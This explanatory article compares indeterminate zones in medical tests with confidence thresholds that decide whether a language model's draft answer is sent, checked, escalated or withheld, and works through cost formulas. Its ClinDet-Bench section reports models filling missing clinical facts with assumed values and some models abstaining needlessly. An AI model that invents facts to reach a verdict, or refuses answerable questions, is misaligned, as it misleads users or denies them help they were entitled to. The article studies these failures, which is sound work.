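# Setting abstention thresholds for AI answers: what indeterminate ranges in medical tests teach

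## Why medical tests and language models need a middle range

Many medical tests measure a quantity, such as the level of a protein in the blood, and turn it into a result that a doctor can act on. Some measurements are too ambiguous for that, so a test may have an indeterminate zone (also called a grey zone or intermediate range), a range of scores that clinicians accept as neither "positive" nor "negative". The operator of a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a question, faces a similar problem. The model's answers can be fluent and wrong, and the operator has to decide how confident to be that an answer is correct before showing it to users. Few publications compare the two problems directly, so most claims about which lessons from one apply to the other are inferences.

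In May 2025 the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, cleared the first blood test for use in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and that test, Lumipulse, has an indeterminate range. The laboratory measures two proteins in the patient's blood plasma and divides one level by the other. Under the FDA's decision summary, a ratio of 0.00370 or less is negative, and the doctor should look for other causes of the patient's cognitive decline. A ratio of 0.00738 or more is positive and means the patient probably has amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of the disease. Ratios between the lower figure, called the rule-out boundary, and the upper one, called the rule-in boundary, are indeterminate. In the study of 499 patients that the FDA reviewed, brain scans or spinal-fluid tests confirmed 91.7% of the positive results and 97.3% of the negative ones, and fewer than 20% of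 the patients had an indeterminate result.

### Where the scores overlap

Indeterminate zones exist because people with and without a disease can have the same test score. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, uses data on creatine kinase, a blood enzyme that tends to be higher in women who carry the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The data cover 134 non-carriers and 75 carriers, and the higher non-carrier scores overlap with the lower carrier scores.

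A single cut-off is a vertical line through this picture. Every carrier to the left of it gets a false negative result, and every non-carrier to the right gets a false positive. Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The sum of the two error rates is smallest where the curves cross, but errors remain even there, concentrated near the line. A score at the crossing is equally common in both groups, so Landsheer compares a decision based on it to a coin flip. Such a decision is also unstable, because a second blood sample from the same woman will give a slightly different value, which can reverse the result.

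Setting two boundaries leaves results undecided where the overlap is greatest. In the statistical model that Landsheer fitted to the enzyme data, the best single cut-off classified 83% of the women correctly. One pair of boundaries left 42% of them undecided and raised accuracy among the rest to 89%. Counted over all the women, wrong results fell from about 17 in 100 to about 7, while correct results fell from 83 in 100 to 51. That trade-off is reasonable if a better test is available for the undecided women, but poor if nothing happens to them afterwards. Fanshawe and Vazquez-Montes note in *How to reduce diagnostic error* that a middle zone spares people with clear results further testing, but that follow-up tests may raise the total cost if many people fall into the zone.

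The required width of the zone depends on the test and how it is used. In *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, Coste and Pouchot (2003) say it depends on how far apart the two groups' average scores are, how much the scores vary, and what risks of false positives and false negatives are acceptable in the setting.

### The basic measures on 1,000 patients

The usual measures of a test all come from one small table. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the test has a single cut-off. The counts below scale up one of Landsheer's worked cases.

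| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Negative result | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients to be tested who have the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 855 of 900, also 95%. Sensitivity and specificity are both calculated down a column, among people whose true state is known.

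A doctor who has a test result needs to read along a row instead. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right, is 95 of 140, or 68%. The negative predictive value is 855 of 860, or 99.4%. About a third of the positive results are wrong, even though the test has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, because healthy people outnumber sick ones nine to one and even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. At 50% prevalence, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 95%.

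The likelihood ratio, which connects the columns to the rows, is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. For a positive result, it is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do, or 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds before the test are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. After a positive result they are 19 to 9, which is again a 68% chance of disease. For a negative result the ratio is 0.05 / 0.95, about 0.053, and the odds fall to 1 to 171. A clinician can use this ratio to combine the chance of disease before the test with the test's result. StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* (2023) treats that combination as the basis of clinical decisions. Individual scores also have likelihood ratios, and at the score where the two curves cross, the ratio is exactly 1 and the odds don't change.

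### From a test result to a draft answer

A language model's draft answer, the answer it would give if it had to answer now, corresponds to the patient's blood sample. A separate procedure gives the draft a confidence score, which is meant to track the chance that the draft is correct. One way to obtain this score is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much the replies agree. Scores are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The operator then sets an answer threshold, the lowest chance of being correct at which the draft goes to the user.

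The system abstains when an answer scores below the threshold, and it can do so in three ways. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chat assistant whether a ticket is refundable, and the draft answer is "yes" with a low score. The assistant can defer its decision until it has looked up the fare rules or asked which fare the passenger bought. It can decline by telling the passenger that it cannot answer, and do nothing more. Or it can escalate by passing the question to an employee, who decides.

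Judging such a gate requires both its coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80% of questions, 90% of them correctly. Counted over all questions, the first model gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), and the second gives far more correct ones (72% against about 5%). These figures don't show which model is better at identifying its own errors, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

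Their measurements on a real system show an overlap much like the one in the blood test. They put trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored each draft by how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. One threshold let 73% of the answers through, and 22% of those were wrong. A stricter threshold let 49% through, and 8.5% of those were wrong. So for every 100 questions, the stricter threshold withheld 24 more answers, and in that middle range of scores about 12 were wrong and 12 were right.

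The terms of the patient table apply to AI answers by analogy, with a wrong draft in place of the disease. Prevalence is the share of drafts that are wrong in the model's actual traffic. Sensitivity is the share of wrong drafts that the gate withholds, and specificity is the share of correct drafts that it lets through. The negative predictive value is the share of sent answers that are right, which equals one minus the selective risk.

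### One boundary or two

A medical test with a middle range needs two thresholds, but an abstention gate needs only one. Both of the test's definite results are useful. After a negative Lumipulse result, for example, the doctor looks for another cause of the symptoms. A very low confidence score has no such use. If the draft answer is "the bridge opened in 1932" and its score is 0.05, the operator knows that 1932 is probably wrong but still does not know the year. The gate's only definite action is therefore to send the answer.

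*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates a pattern recognition rule by the engineer C. K. Chow, which accepts the most probable class if its probability reaches a threshold *t* and otherwise makes no decision. With only two classes, this one threshold produces two boundaries. If *p* is the probability of disease, the rule gives a positive result when *p* ≥ *t*, a negative one when *p* ≤ 1 − *t*, and none in between. With *t* at 0.9, the indeterminate zone runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The lower boundary exists because a 5% chance of disease is a 95% chance of no disease. The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no question, where a 5% chance that "yes" is correct is a good reason to answer "no". A question with hundreds of possible answers has no such lower boundary, because ruling out one answer leaves all the others.

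The difference therefore depends on the kind of decision, not on whether it is made in medicine or computing. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a medical system with a one-sided gate, meaning that a low confidence score never counts as proof of a different diagnosis. A classifier proposes a diagnosis from a patient's notes, and fixed rules either accept it or defer it for review. The rules accept a diagnosis only if its confidence score is above a threshold, the notes contain supporting evidence, and the risk of a language mix-up is low.

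Language models also need a second boundary once a further step is available, to determine when that step is worth its cost. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) study chains of language models in which a small, cheap model sees every question first. If its confidence is high, the user gets its answer. If its confidence is lower, the question goes to a larger model, and if it is very low, the system declines to answer immediately. Every model has these two thresholds except the last, which has only one because there is no later model to take the question.

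The lower boundary helps because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so a very low score early in the chain often predicts that the large model would also have to decline. Zellinger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which only the last model could decline. Across six benchmarks, cost fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, while the system declined 4.1% more often. Their combined measure of errors, cost and unanswered questions improved by only 2.2% on average, and on some benchmarks the lower boundary made results slightly worse.

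Robots that take spoken or written orders come even closer to the medical pattern, because refusing an impossible order is itself a correct result. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) builds a gate that executes an instruction, asks the person about it, or refuses it. Derner derives the boundaries from how serious each mistake is. When an instruction is either clear or impossible to carry out, the robot executes it if the chance that it is clear exceeds 2/3, refuses if the chance is below 1/4, and asks in between. Once the person has replied, the robot can only execute or refuse, so the middle range disappears.

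### How the idea developed

Chow worked on machines that read printed characters from business documents, where a wrong character could be worse than a rejected one. Chow published a first paper in 1957 and then, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the best rejection rule and showed that the error rate of any system that follows the rule can be calculated from its rejection rates. Hellman and Raviv note that the threshold depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

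Medicine's case for a middle range began with a complaint about how researchers evaluated tests. They used four-cell tables like the one above, which had no place for patients with unclear results. Simel, Feussner, DeLong and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, observed that researchers either dropped these patients or forced them into a cell where they did not belong, and proposed a six-cell table with a row for results that are neither positive nor negative. The physician Alvan Feinstein argued in 1990 that two-way models did not fit the three-zone decisions that clinicians make. Two-way models have persisted. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, finds that standard models of when to order a test still treat it as having a fixed sensitivity and specificity, and that doctors who follow them will test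 too little.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied Chow's problem for programs that learn from examples. They defined coverage and risk in the form that work on language models now uses, and named medical diagnosis as a typical application. They also proved that, for some distributions of cases, a program that must never err has to reject every case, even with simple classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line.

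### Partly right answers and missing reference standards

All of these methods assume that each case is either right or wrong. Each patient in the Lumipulse study either had amyloid plaques or did not, but an open-ended answer can be partly right. A five-sentence reply may contain four true statements and one wrong date, and the patient table has no column for such a reply. An operator has to define "correct" before "the chance of being correct" has a definite meaning. The definition might require every statement to be true, or only the main point. A stricter definition lowers the measured accuracy of the same answers.

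The assumption also requires a reference standard, an independent procedure that establishes the truth. Zhang and colleagues used short factual questions with known answers, and had a second language model mark each reply against them. Most questions from real users don't come with a known answer, and a request for career advice is unlikely to have one. Medical reference standards are also imperfect, since specialists who read the same scan or tissue sample sometimes disagree. But a doctor whose patient has an indeterminate Lumipulse result can order a brain scan, while the operator of a chat assistant may have no way to check whether a withheld answer was right.

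## Sort the kinds of non-answer before setting a threshold

Suppose an airline's chat assistant withholds 30 of 100 answers, and its operator wonders whether the answer threshold is too high. The log shows that 12 of the 30 followed a failed lookup in the fare database, 8 came from passengers who had not said which ticket they meant, and 10 had low confidence scores. Lowering the threshold makes sense only for those last 10. In the other 20 cases, the assistant would be sending passengers guesses about fares it had not retrieved. Medical tests can also fail to give a positive or negative result for several reasons, so doctors have a similar sorting problem.

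### Invalid and valid inconclusive results

Simel and colleagues, who proposed the six-cell table, also named three kinds of unclear result in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) restate the definitions in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet minimum standards, such as a urine culture contaminated with skin bacteria. An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio between those of a negative and a positive result. An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the doctor learns nothing new from it.

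In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a positive result raised the chance of disease from 10% to 68%. An intermediate result with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise it only to 25%, and an indeterminate one would leave it at 10%. An uninterpretable result gives the doctor no score to calculate with. (Simel's "indeterminate" is narrower than the indeterminate zone of a test, which usually contains intermediate results too. Shinkins and colleagues complain that researchers use the three terms interchangeably.)

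Shinkins and colleagues reduce the three kinds to two. An inconclusive result is invalid if the measurement is missing or unreadable, and valid if the test worked but the value is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. This division helps predict what repeating the test will show. If a urine culture was contaminated for reasons unrelated to the patient's illness, the doctor can take another sample. After a valid inconclusive result, a repeat should give a similar value, apart from random measurement error and changes in the patient, so the doctor needs a different kind of evidence.

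An invalid result can also be informative. Shinkins and colleagues cite heart ultrasound research which found that the weight of the aortic valve, which increases as calcium builds up, was related to whether doctors could read the image. Discarding the unreadable images as random failures would lose that information.

### Failed controls and borderline counts in tuberculosis tests

Two blood tests for tuberculosis infection, T-SPOT.TB and QuantiFERON-TB Gold Plus, measure how strongly a patient's immune cells react to proteins from the bacterium. Each test has a negative control, which contains none of these proteins and should show almost no reaction. Each also has a positive control, which contains a substance that stimulates immune cells in general and should show a strong reaction. Mazurek, Jereb and colleagues (2010) explain in *Updated Guidelines for Using Interferon Gamma Release Assays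 to Detect Mycobacterium tuberculosis* that without the positive control, the laboratory would report a negative result if poor handling had left the cells unable to react.

T-SPOT counts spots, one for each reacting cell. Under the US *T-SPOT.TB Package Insert*, the laboratory subtracts the negative control's count from the count in each of two wells with tuberculosis proteins, and uses the higher figure. Eight or more spots is positive, five to seven is borderline, and four or fewer is negative. The result is invalid if the negative control has more than 10 spots, and usually also if the positive control has fewer than 20. QuantiFERON has no official borderline category, and laboratories report a failed control as "indeterminate", which is "uninterpretable" in Simel's terms.

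The first step is nearly the same for all of these results, but later steps differ. CDC's *Clinical Testing Guidance for Tuberculosis* suggests repeating the blood test or doing a skin test, whether the result was borderline, indeterminate or invalid. If a second T-SPOT sample is also borderline, the package insert directs the doctor to other tests and to the patient's history of exposure.

A second test resolves most indeterminate results and most borderline ones. In *Retrospective Performance Analyses of over Two Million U.S. QuantiFERON Blood Sample Results*, a second sample resolved 64% of indeterminate results when taken within 30 days of the first and 77% when taken later. *Utility of the T-SPOT®.TB test's borderline category to increase test resolution* (2018) covers 645,947 T-SPOT tests, of which 1.8% were borderline. Of the 5,044 borderline results that doctors followed up with a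 second test, 59.2% became negative, 20.0% became positive and 20.2% stayed borderline.

That last figure is lower than one would expect if valid results were repeatable. This is probably because the borderline range is only three spots wide, so ordinary variation between two samples is enough to move many patients out of it. A repeat is therefore worth trying when random error is large compared with the width of the range, and a second borderline result is a good reason to stop.

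The mix of failures and borderline results differs greatly between settings. *Latent and subclinical tuberculosis in HIV infected patients* (Kall, Coyne and colleagues, 2012) reports that 40 of 542 T-SPOT tests (7.4%) at a London HIV clinic were indeterminate. Fifteen samples had too few cells, the positive control failed in 11, and the negative control reacted too strongly in nine. In three samples the cells did not separate in the centrifuge, and in two the carbon dioxide supply failed. All 40 were failed measurements, so changing the cut-off would not have resolved any of them. Of the 22 patients who gave a second sample, 18 got a definite result.

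The London laboratory used a single cut-off, but the US rules would have classed ten of its definite results as borderline. Failed measurements outnumbered these borderline results four to one. In the set of 645,947 tests, borderline results were more common than invalid ones, at 1.8% compared with 0.6%. An operator who sees only a total abstention rate cannot tell whether failures or borderline cases account for most of it.

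Failures can also be more common in certain patients. In *Poor concordance between interferon-γ release assays and tuberculin skin tests* (2009), Talati, Seybold and colleagues tested 336 people with HIV in Atlanta, and 14% of their T-SPOT results were indeterminate. The odds of an indeterminate result were about 3.4 times as high in patients with very low counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. For these patients, Talati and colleagues propose a retest, a larger blood sample or a different test. Kall and colleagues found no link between low CD4 counts and indeterminate results.

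The clearest case of an informative failure comes from a hospital in Grenoble. In *Optimizing diagnosis of Mycobacterium tuberculosis latent infection*, Amen, Dumestre-Pérard and colleagues (2026) looked at 6,600 QuantiFERON tests, 57 of which failed because the negative control reacted too strongly. Thirty-four of those patients gave new blood. Of these, 31 tested positive, three were indeterminate again and none tested negative, whereas only 9% of the original results were positive. Tuberculosis infection may itself raise the background reaction. The group was small, though, and 82% of those retested came from countries where tuberculosis is common, which explains part of the difference. Eight patients were retested with both QuantiFERON and another blood test, T-SPOT. In four of them, QuantiFERON failed again but T-SPOT was positive, so repeating QuantiFERON alone would have left them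 without an answer.

### Which non-answers a threshold governs

A language model's non-answers can be sorted in the same way. The matches below are inferences from the medical categories.

| Reason for no answer | Example | Medical counterpart | Next step | Does the answer threshold govern it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or retrieval failure | The fare database times out | Failed control | Retry, then try another source | No |
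| Missing facts in the question | The passenger doesn't name the fare | Missing item in a clinical score | Ask, if the fact could change the answer | No |
| Ambiguous question | "When is the Portland flight?", when the airline serves two Portlands | Unclear test order | Ask which one, or answer for both | No |
| Unknowable matter | "Will my flight in March be late?" | No test exists | Explain why, and give past delay rates | No |
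| Known subject, low confidence | Repeated drafts disagree about a baggage rule | Score in the indeterminate zone | Get different evidence, or else decline or escalate | Yes |
| Refusal on policy grounds | A request for another passenger's phone number | A clear result that the doctor must keep confidential | Decline and explain the rule | No |

A threshold works when there is a draft answer that is either right or wrong, the system had what it needed to produce it, and the only reason to withhold it is that it may be wrong. Of the six rows, only the low-confidence one meets all three conditions. In the policy row, the assistant may have the right phone number with a score of 0.99, but a higher score would not make sending it more acceptable. In the Portland case, the draft may also score 0.99 because every repeated draft gives the same time for the flight to Portland, Oregon. But the passenger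 meant Portland, Maine, and the score measured only confidence in the answer to one reading of the question.

Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't show why an answer is uncertain. The strongest objection to sorting non-answers is that such a score would already account for every kind except policy. If the passenger hasn't named a fare and 60% of fares are refundable, "yes" has a 60% chance of being right, and a threshold of 0.9 withholds it. But the score would also be 0.6 if the database timed out or the model's recall of the rule was unreliable. The missing fare calls for a question, the timeout for a retry and the unreliable recall for a different source. An operator who lowers the threshold to 0.5 to reduce abstentions would send all three drafts, including the two that a few seconds' work could have settled.

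Tool failures need a separate check because they can look like answers. A broken search may return an empty list, and the model then drafts "you have no bookings". In a blood test, the positive control prevents this kind of false negative. The equivalent for a search tool would be a query whose result the operator already knows, such as a search for a test booking. If the tool cannot find the test booking, an empty list for a real passenger is not evidence that the passenger has no bookings. The Grenoble results are also a reason to keep a record of failures. If lookups repeatedly fail for one booking number while others succeed, the passenger may have mistyped it.

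### When missing facts do not matter

Missing information is not always a reason to abstain. Under the T-SPOT rules, a weak positive control normally makes the result invalid, but a positive result stands even if the control fails. The control is meant to show that the cells can react, and a strong reaction to the tuberculosis proteins already shows that.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can reason this way about clinical scores, which add up points for a patient's findings and compare the total with a cut-off. One such score, CHADS2, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke or brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

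Let *L* be the lowest total that the known facts allow, *H* the highest, and *T* the cut-off. If *L* ≥ *T*, the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing facts are. If *H* < *T*, the patient cannot meet it. The result depends on the missing facts only when *L* < *T* ≤ *H*. For example, suppose a 65-year-old man has had a stroke, and there is no information about heart failure, blood pressure history or diabetes. His total is between 2 and 5, so he is at high risk, and a model that abstains is wrong. If the notes also leave out the stroke, the range is 0 to 5, and the model should abstain.

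The benchmark uses 16 such scores and 188 invented cases that a physician wrote and labelled. The information is complete in 64 cases, incomplete but sufficient in 60, and insufficient in 64. Watanabe and colleagues first asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to explain each score, and then counted a model's answers only for the scores it had explained correctly. The model chose "met", "not met" or "unable to determine" for each case.

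With complete information, the models were right in 95% to 100% of cases. The table gives their accuracy on the incomplete cases, first with a plain prompt and then with a prompt that set out the range calculation and worked through three examples.

| Model | Sufficient facts, plain prompt | Insufficient facts, plain prompt | Sufficient facts, worked examples | Insufficient facts, worked examples |
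|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 9% | 94% | 96% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 39% | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 58% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 53% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 60% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% | 64% | 93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 41% | 89% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 52% | 98% | 90% |

Each percentage rests on 42 to 64 cases, so a gap of a few points means little. Most of the large errors with the plain prompt are verdicts that the facts did not support. In 186 of the 245 errors that the physician classified, the model filled in a missing fact with a plausible value, typically by assuming that a condition was absent when the notes did not mention it. In another 41, the model gave up because information was missing, or chose the more serious verdict as a precaution.

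Watanabe and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned of terrible consequences for any mistake and told the model to abstain if unsure. Accuracy on the insufficient cases rose for seven of the eight models, but never above 75%. Their data don't show that reducing premature verdicts inevitably increases unnecessary abstention, although the researchers conclude that it does. The correlation between accuracy on the insufficient cases and accuracy on the complete ones was weak (−0.35) and not statistically significant. The worked examples brought both to 88% or more in every model, though they slightly increased abstentions when the information was complete.

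Each model reviewed its own answers in a separate session, but keeping only the answers it judged correct did not improve accuracy on the insufficient cases. A graded confidence score might do better than this yes-or-no review, but the result is a reason not to rely on a threshold to catch missing facts.

Watanabe and colleagues regard worked examples as a poor remedy because patients and trainees cannot write them. An operator with written rules is better placed to write them, and can even leave the range calculation to ordinary code. Suppose an airline refunds any ticket cancelled within 24 hours of booking, and only flexible fares after that. A passenger who booked an hour ago and wants to cancel now gets a "yes" without naming the fare, but one who booked last week has to be asked which fare they bought. The method needs an explicit rule and a known set of possible values for each missing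 fact, and many questions people ask a chat assistant have neither.

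## Turn the costs of errors and delays into thresholds

After an operator has dealt with failed lookups, missing facts and policy refusals, the remaining doubtful drafts are those that may be wrong. The system should send one only if its probability of being correct is above a threshold, which depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a withheld one. Doctors make the same comparison when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and they have had a formula for it since the 1970s. The formula applies to language models almost unchanged, but the hard part in both fields is estimating how much harm each kind of error does.

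### The treatment threshold

A doctor who has run out of tests still has to decide whether to treat. Let *P* be the chance that the patient has the disease. Leaving a sick patient untreated forfeits the benefit of treatment, *B*. Treating a healthy patient causes some harm, *H*, such as side effects and expense. On average, withholding treatment costs *P* × *B* and treating costs (1 − *P*) × *H*, so treatment is the better choice when

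(1 − *P*) × *H* < *P* × *B*

which rearranges to

*P* > *H* / (*B* + *H*) = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced in 1975. *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, applies it to an influenza drug that costs $60 and shortens the illness by a day, a benefit valued at $160. Treating someone without flu wastes $60, and failing to treat someone with flu forfeits a net benefit of $100 ($160 − $60). The threshold is therefore $60/($60 + $100), or 37.5%.

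*B* and *H* are differences between outcomes, so they depend on the cost of the right decision as well as the wrong one. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* includes a table that assigns a cost of 95 to a missed disease, 15 to a treated disease, 5 to an unneeded intervention and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. *B* is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and *H* is 5 − 0 = 5, which gives a threshold of 5/(80 + 5), or about 6%.

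### Two thresholds when a test is available

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended the calculation to doctors who can still order a test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, should treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold, and should test only between the two.

One reason is that a test can be too weak to change the decision. The flu test in the UCSF chapter has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, so a positive result multiplies the odds of flu by 15 and a negative one multiplies them by 0.26. The treatment threshold is 37.5%, or odds of 0.6. A patient whose chance of flu starts below about 4% (odds of 0.6 / 15 = 0.04) would stay under that threshold even after a positive result. A patient who starts above about 70% (odds of 0.6 / 0.26 = 2.3) would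 need treatment even after a negative result.

The other reason is that the test has a cost of its own, *T*. With that included, the thresholds are

testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × *H* + *T*] / [sensitivity × *B* + (1 − specificity) × *H*]

test-treatment threshold = [specificity × *H* − *T*] / [(1 − sensitivity) × *B* + specificity × *H*].

For a flu test that costs $10, the thresholds are 13/78 = 17% and 47/82 = 57%. The cost of the test narrows the range between them from both ends.

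### The answer threshold

Suppose the operator of the airline's chat assistant estimates that a wrong answer about a fare costs 20, counting the passenger's loss as well as the airline's. Escalating the question costs 4, for the employee's time and the passenger's wait. A correct answer costs nothing. (The figures are invented, and the unit could be a dollar.) If *p* is the chance that the draft is correct, sending it costs (1 − *p*) × 20 on average. The assistant should send it when

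(1 − *p*) × 20 < 4, which means 1 − *p* < 0.20, or *p* > 0.80.

In general, the answer threshold is 1 − *A*/*E*, where *A* is the cost of abstaining and *E* the cost of an error.

This is the treatment threshold again, where sending a draft corresponds to treating a patient, and a correct draft corresponds to disease. (In the patient table, a wrong draft corresponded to disease.) Withholding a correct draft wastes 4, so *B* is 4. Sending a wrong draft costs 20, but escalating it would have cost 4, so *H* is the difference, 16. The formula gives 16/(4 + 16) = 0.80. The calculation assumes that employees always answer correctly. If they were wrong 5% of the time, escalation would cost 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5, and the threshold would fall to 0.75.

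Researchers who score models usually award points instead of counting costs. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. The expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is above zero when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). In the airline example, *L* is 16/4 = 4, and the threshold is again 0.80. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes evaluations that run the formula backwards. They choose a threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), so a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (Whether a model abstains correctly when a prompt states such a penalty is a separate matter.)

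If abstaining scores zero, an unnecessary refusal loses only the point a correct answer would have earned. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a further penalty *C* when a model refuses a question it had enough information to answer. The threshold for answering becomes (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* at 9, a refusal penalty of 2 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.70. If *C* is as large as *L*, the model should always answer.

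### Adding a check

Suppose the assistant can also check a draft, for example by having a second program compare it with the fare rules. The check costs 0.5. It passes 95% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones. The assistant escalates any draft that fails.

If the draft is correct, the average cost of this route is 0.5 for the check plus 4 in the 5% of cases that fail it, which makes 0.7. If the draft is wrong, the cost is 0.5, plus 20 in the 20% of cases that slip through, plus 4 in the 80% that go to an employee, which makes 7.7. Averaged over both possibilities, checking costs

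0.7 × *p* + 7.7 × (1 − *p*) = 7.7 − 7*p*.

Checking has a lower expected cost than escalating at once when 7.7 − 7*p* < 4, or *p* > 3.7/7 = 0.53. It has a lower expected cost than sending the draft unchecked when 7.7 − 7*p* < 20 − 20*p*, or *p* < 12.3/13 = 0.95. The assistant should therefore escalate when *p* is below 0.53, check the draft when *p* is from 0.53 to 0.95, and send it unchecked when *p* is above 0.95. The medical formulas give the same two thresholds with *B* = 4, *H* = 16, *T* = 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80.

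| Chance that the draft is correct | Cost of sending | Cost of checking | Cost of escalating | Cheapest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 | Escalate |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Escalate |
| 0.60 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | Check |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | Check |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | Check |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 4.0 | Send |

The check saves most at 0.80, the old threshold, where sending and escalating cost the same. At 0.98, it costs more than it saves. Only two of 100 such drafts are wrong. Checking all 100 would catch 1.6 of them on average and save about 26, but the checks would cost 50 and needless escalations of correct drafts another 20.

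The calculation also assumes that the check works equally well at every confidence level. This is false if the check tends to miss the same wrong answers that get high confidence scores.

A check can also cost too much to use at all. If this check were free, it would be worth running from 0.46 to 0.98. As its cost rises, the range narrows toward 0.80 and disappears at a cost of 2.4. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated this limit, the "maximal test cost", for clinics in rural Burkina Faso. For feverish children under five in the rainy season, the limit was €0.44 and the test cost €0.71. Since malaria caused 63% of these children's fevers, the clinics should treat them without testing.

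The result for older patients depended heavily on the value given to a life. In the rainy season, malaria caused 25% of their fevers. If the clinic counts only deaths, it should test these patients, because 25% lies between the thresholds of 3% and 61%. If it also counts money and values each death averted at €3,150, it should neither test them nor give them the standard drug. Bisoffi and colleagues suggest a cheaper drug combination, given without a test, as a possible alternative.

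Delays add to the cost of escalating. If the airline's employees are away until Monday and the longer wait raises that cost from 4 to 8, the threshold without a check falls from 0.80 to 0.60. With the check, the assistant should escalate only below 0.29 and answer above 0.91. An operator could reasonably use one pair of boundaries during office hours and another at weekends.

### A test on support tickets

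Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, applied the one-threshold version to a public set of 47,837 IT help-desk tickets. A program assigns each ticket to one of eight queues or leaves it to a person. Gupta set the cost of a correct assignment at 0, human sorting at 1 and a wrong assignment at 5, which gives a threshold of 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. These costs are illustrative and don't come from a real help desk.

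The main program was a simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies. The table gives its results on 9,567 tickets outside its training data.

| Threshold on the raw score | Tickets assigned automatically | Correct among those | Average cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
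| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

Gupta chose 0.60, the threshold with the lowest cost on a separate set of tickets. On the test tickets, this threshold cut the average cost by 38.1% and reduced wrong assignments from 15.3% to 3.5% of all tickets.

A threshold of 0.60 cost less than the calculated 0.80 because the classifier's scores understated its accuracy. The table implies that the classifier was right on about 84% of tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70, which is above the break-even point, and on about 73% of those between 0.50 and 0.60, which is below it. Applying 0.80 to the raw scores would have cost an operator 18% more than necessary. The formula held, but a threshold derived from costs applies to the true chance of being correct, and a raw score may be on a different scale.

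The table also shows that accuracy among the assigned tickets can be much higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, 95% of them were right, because the threshold is only the lowest score at which the program assigns a ticket, and most assigned tickets score higher.

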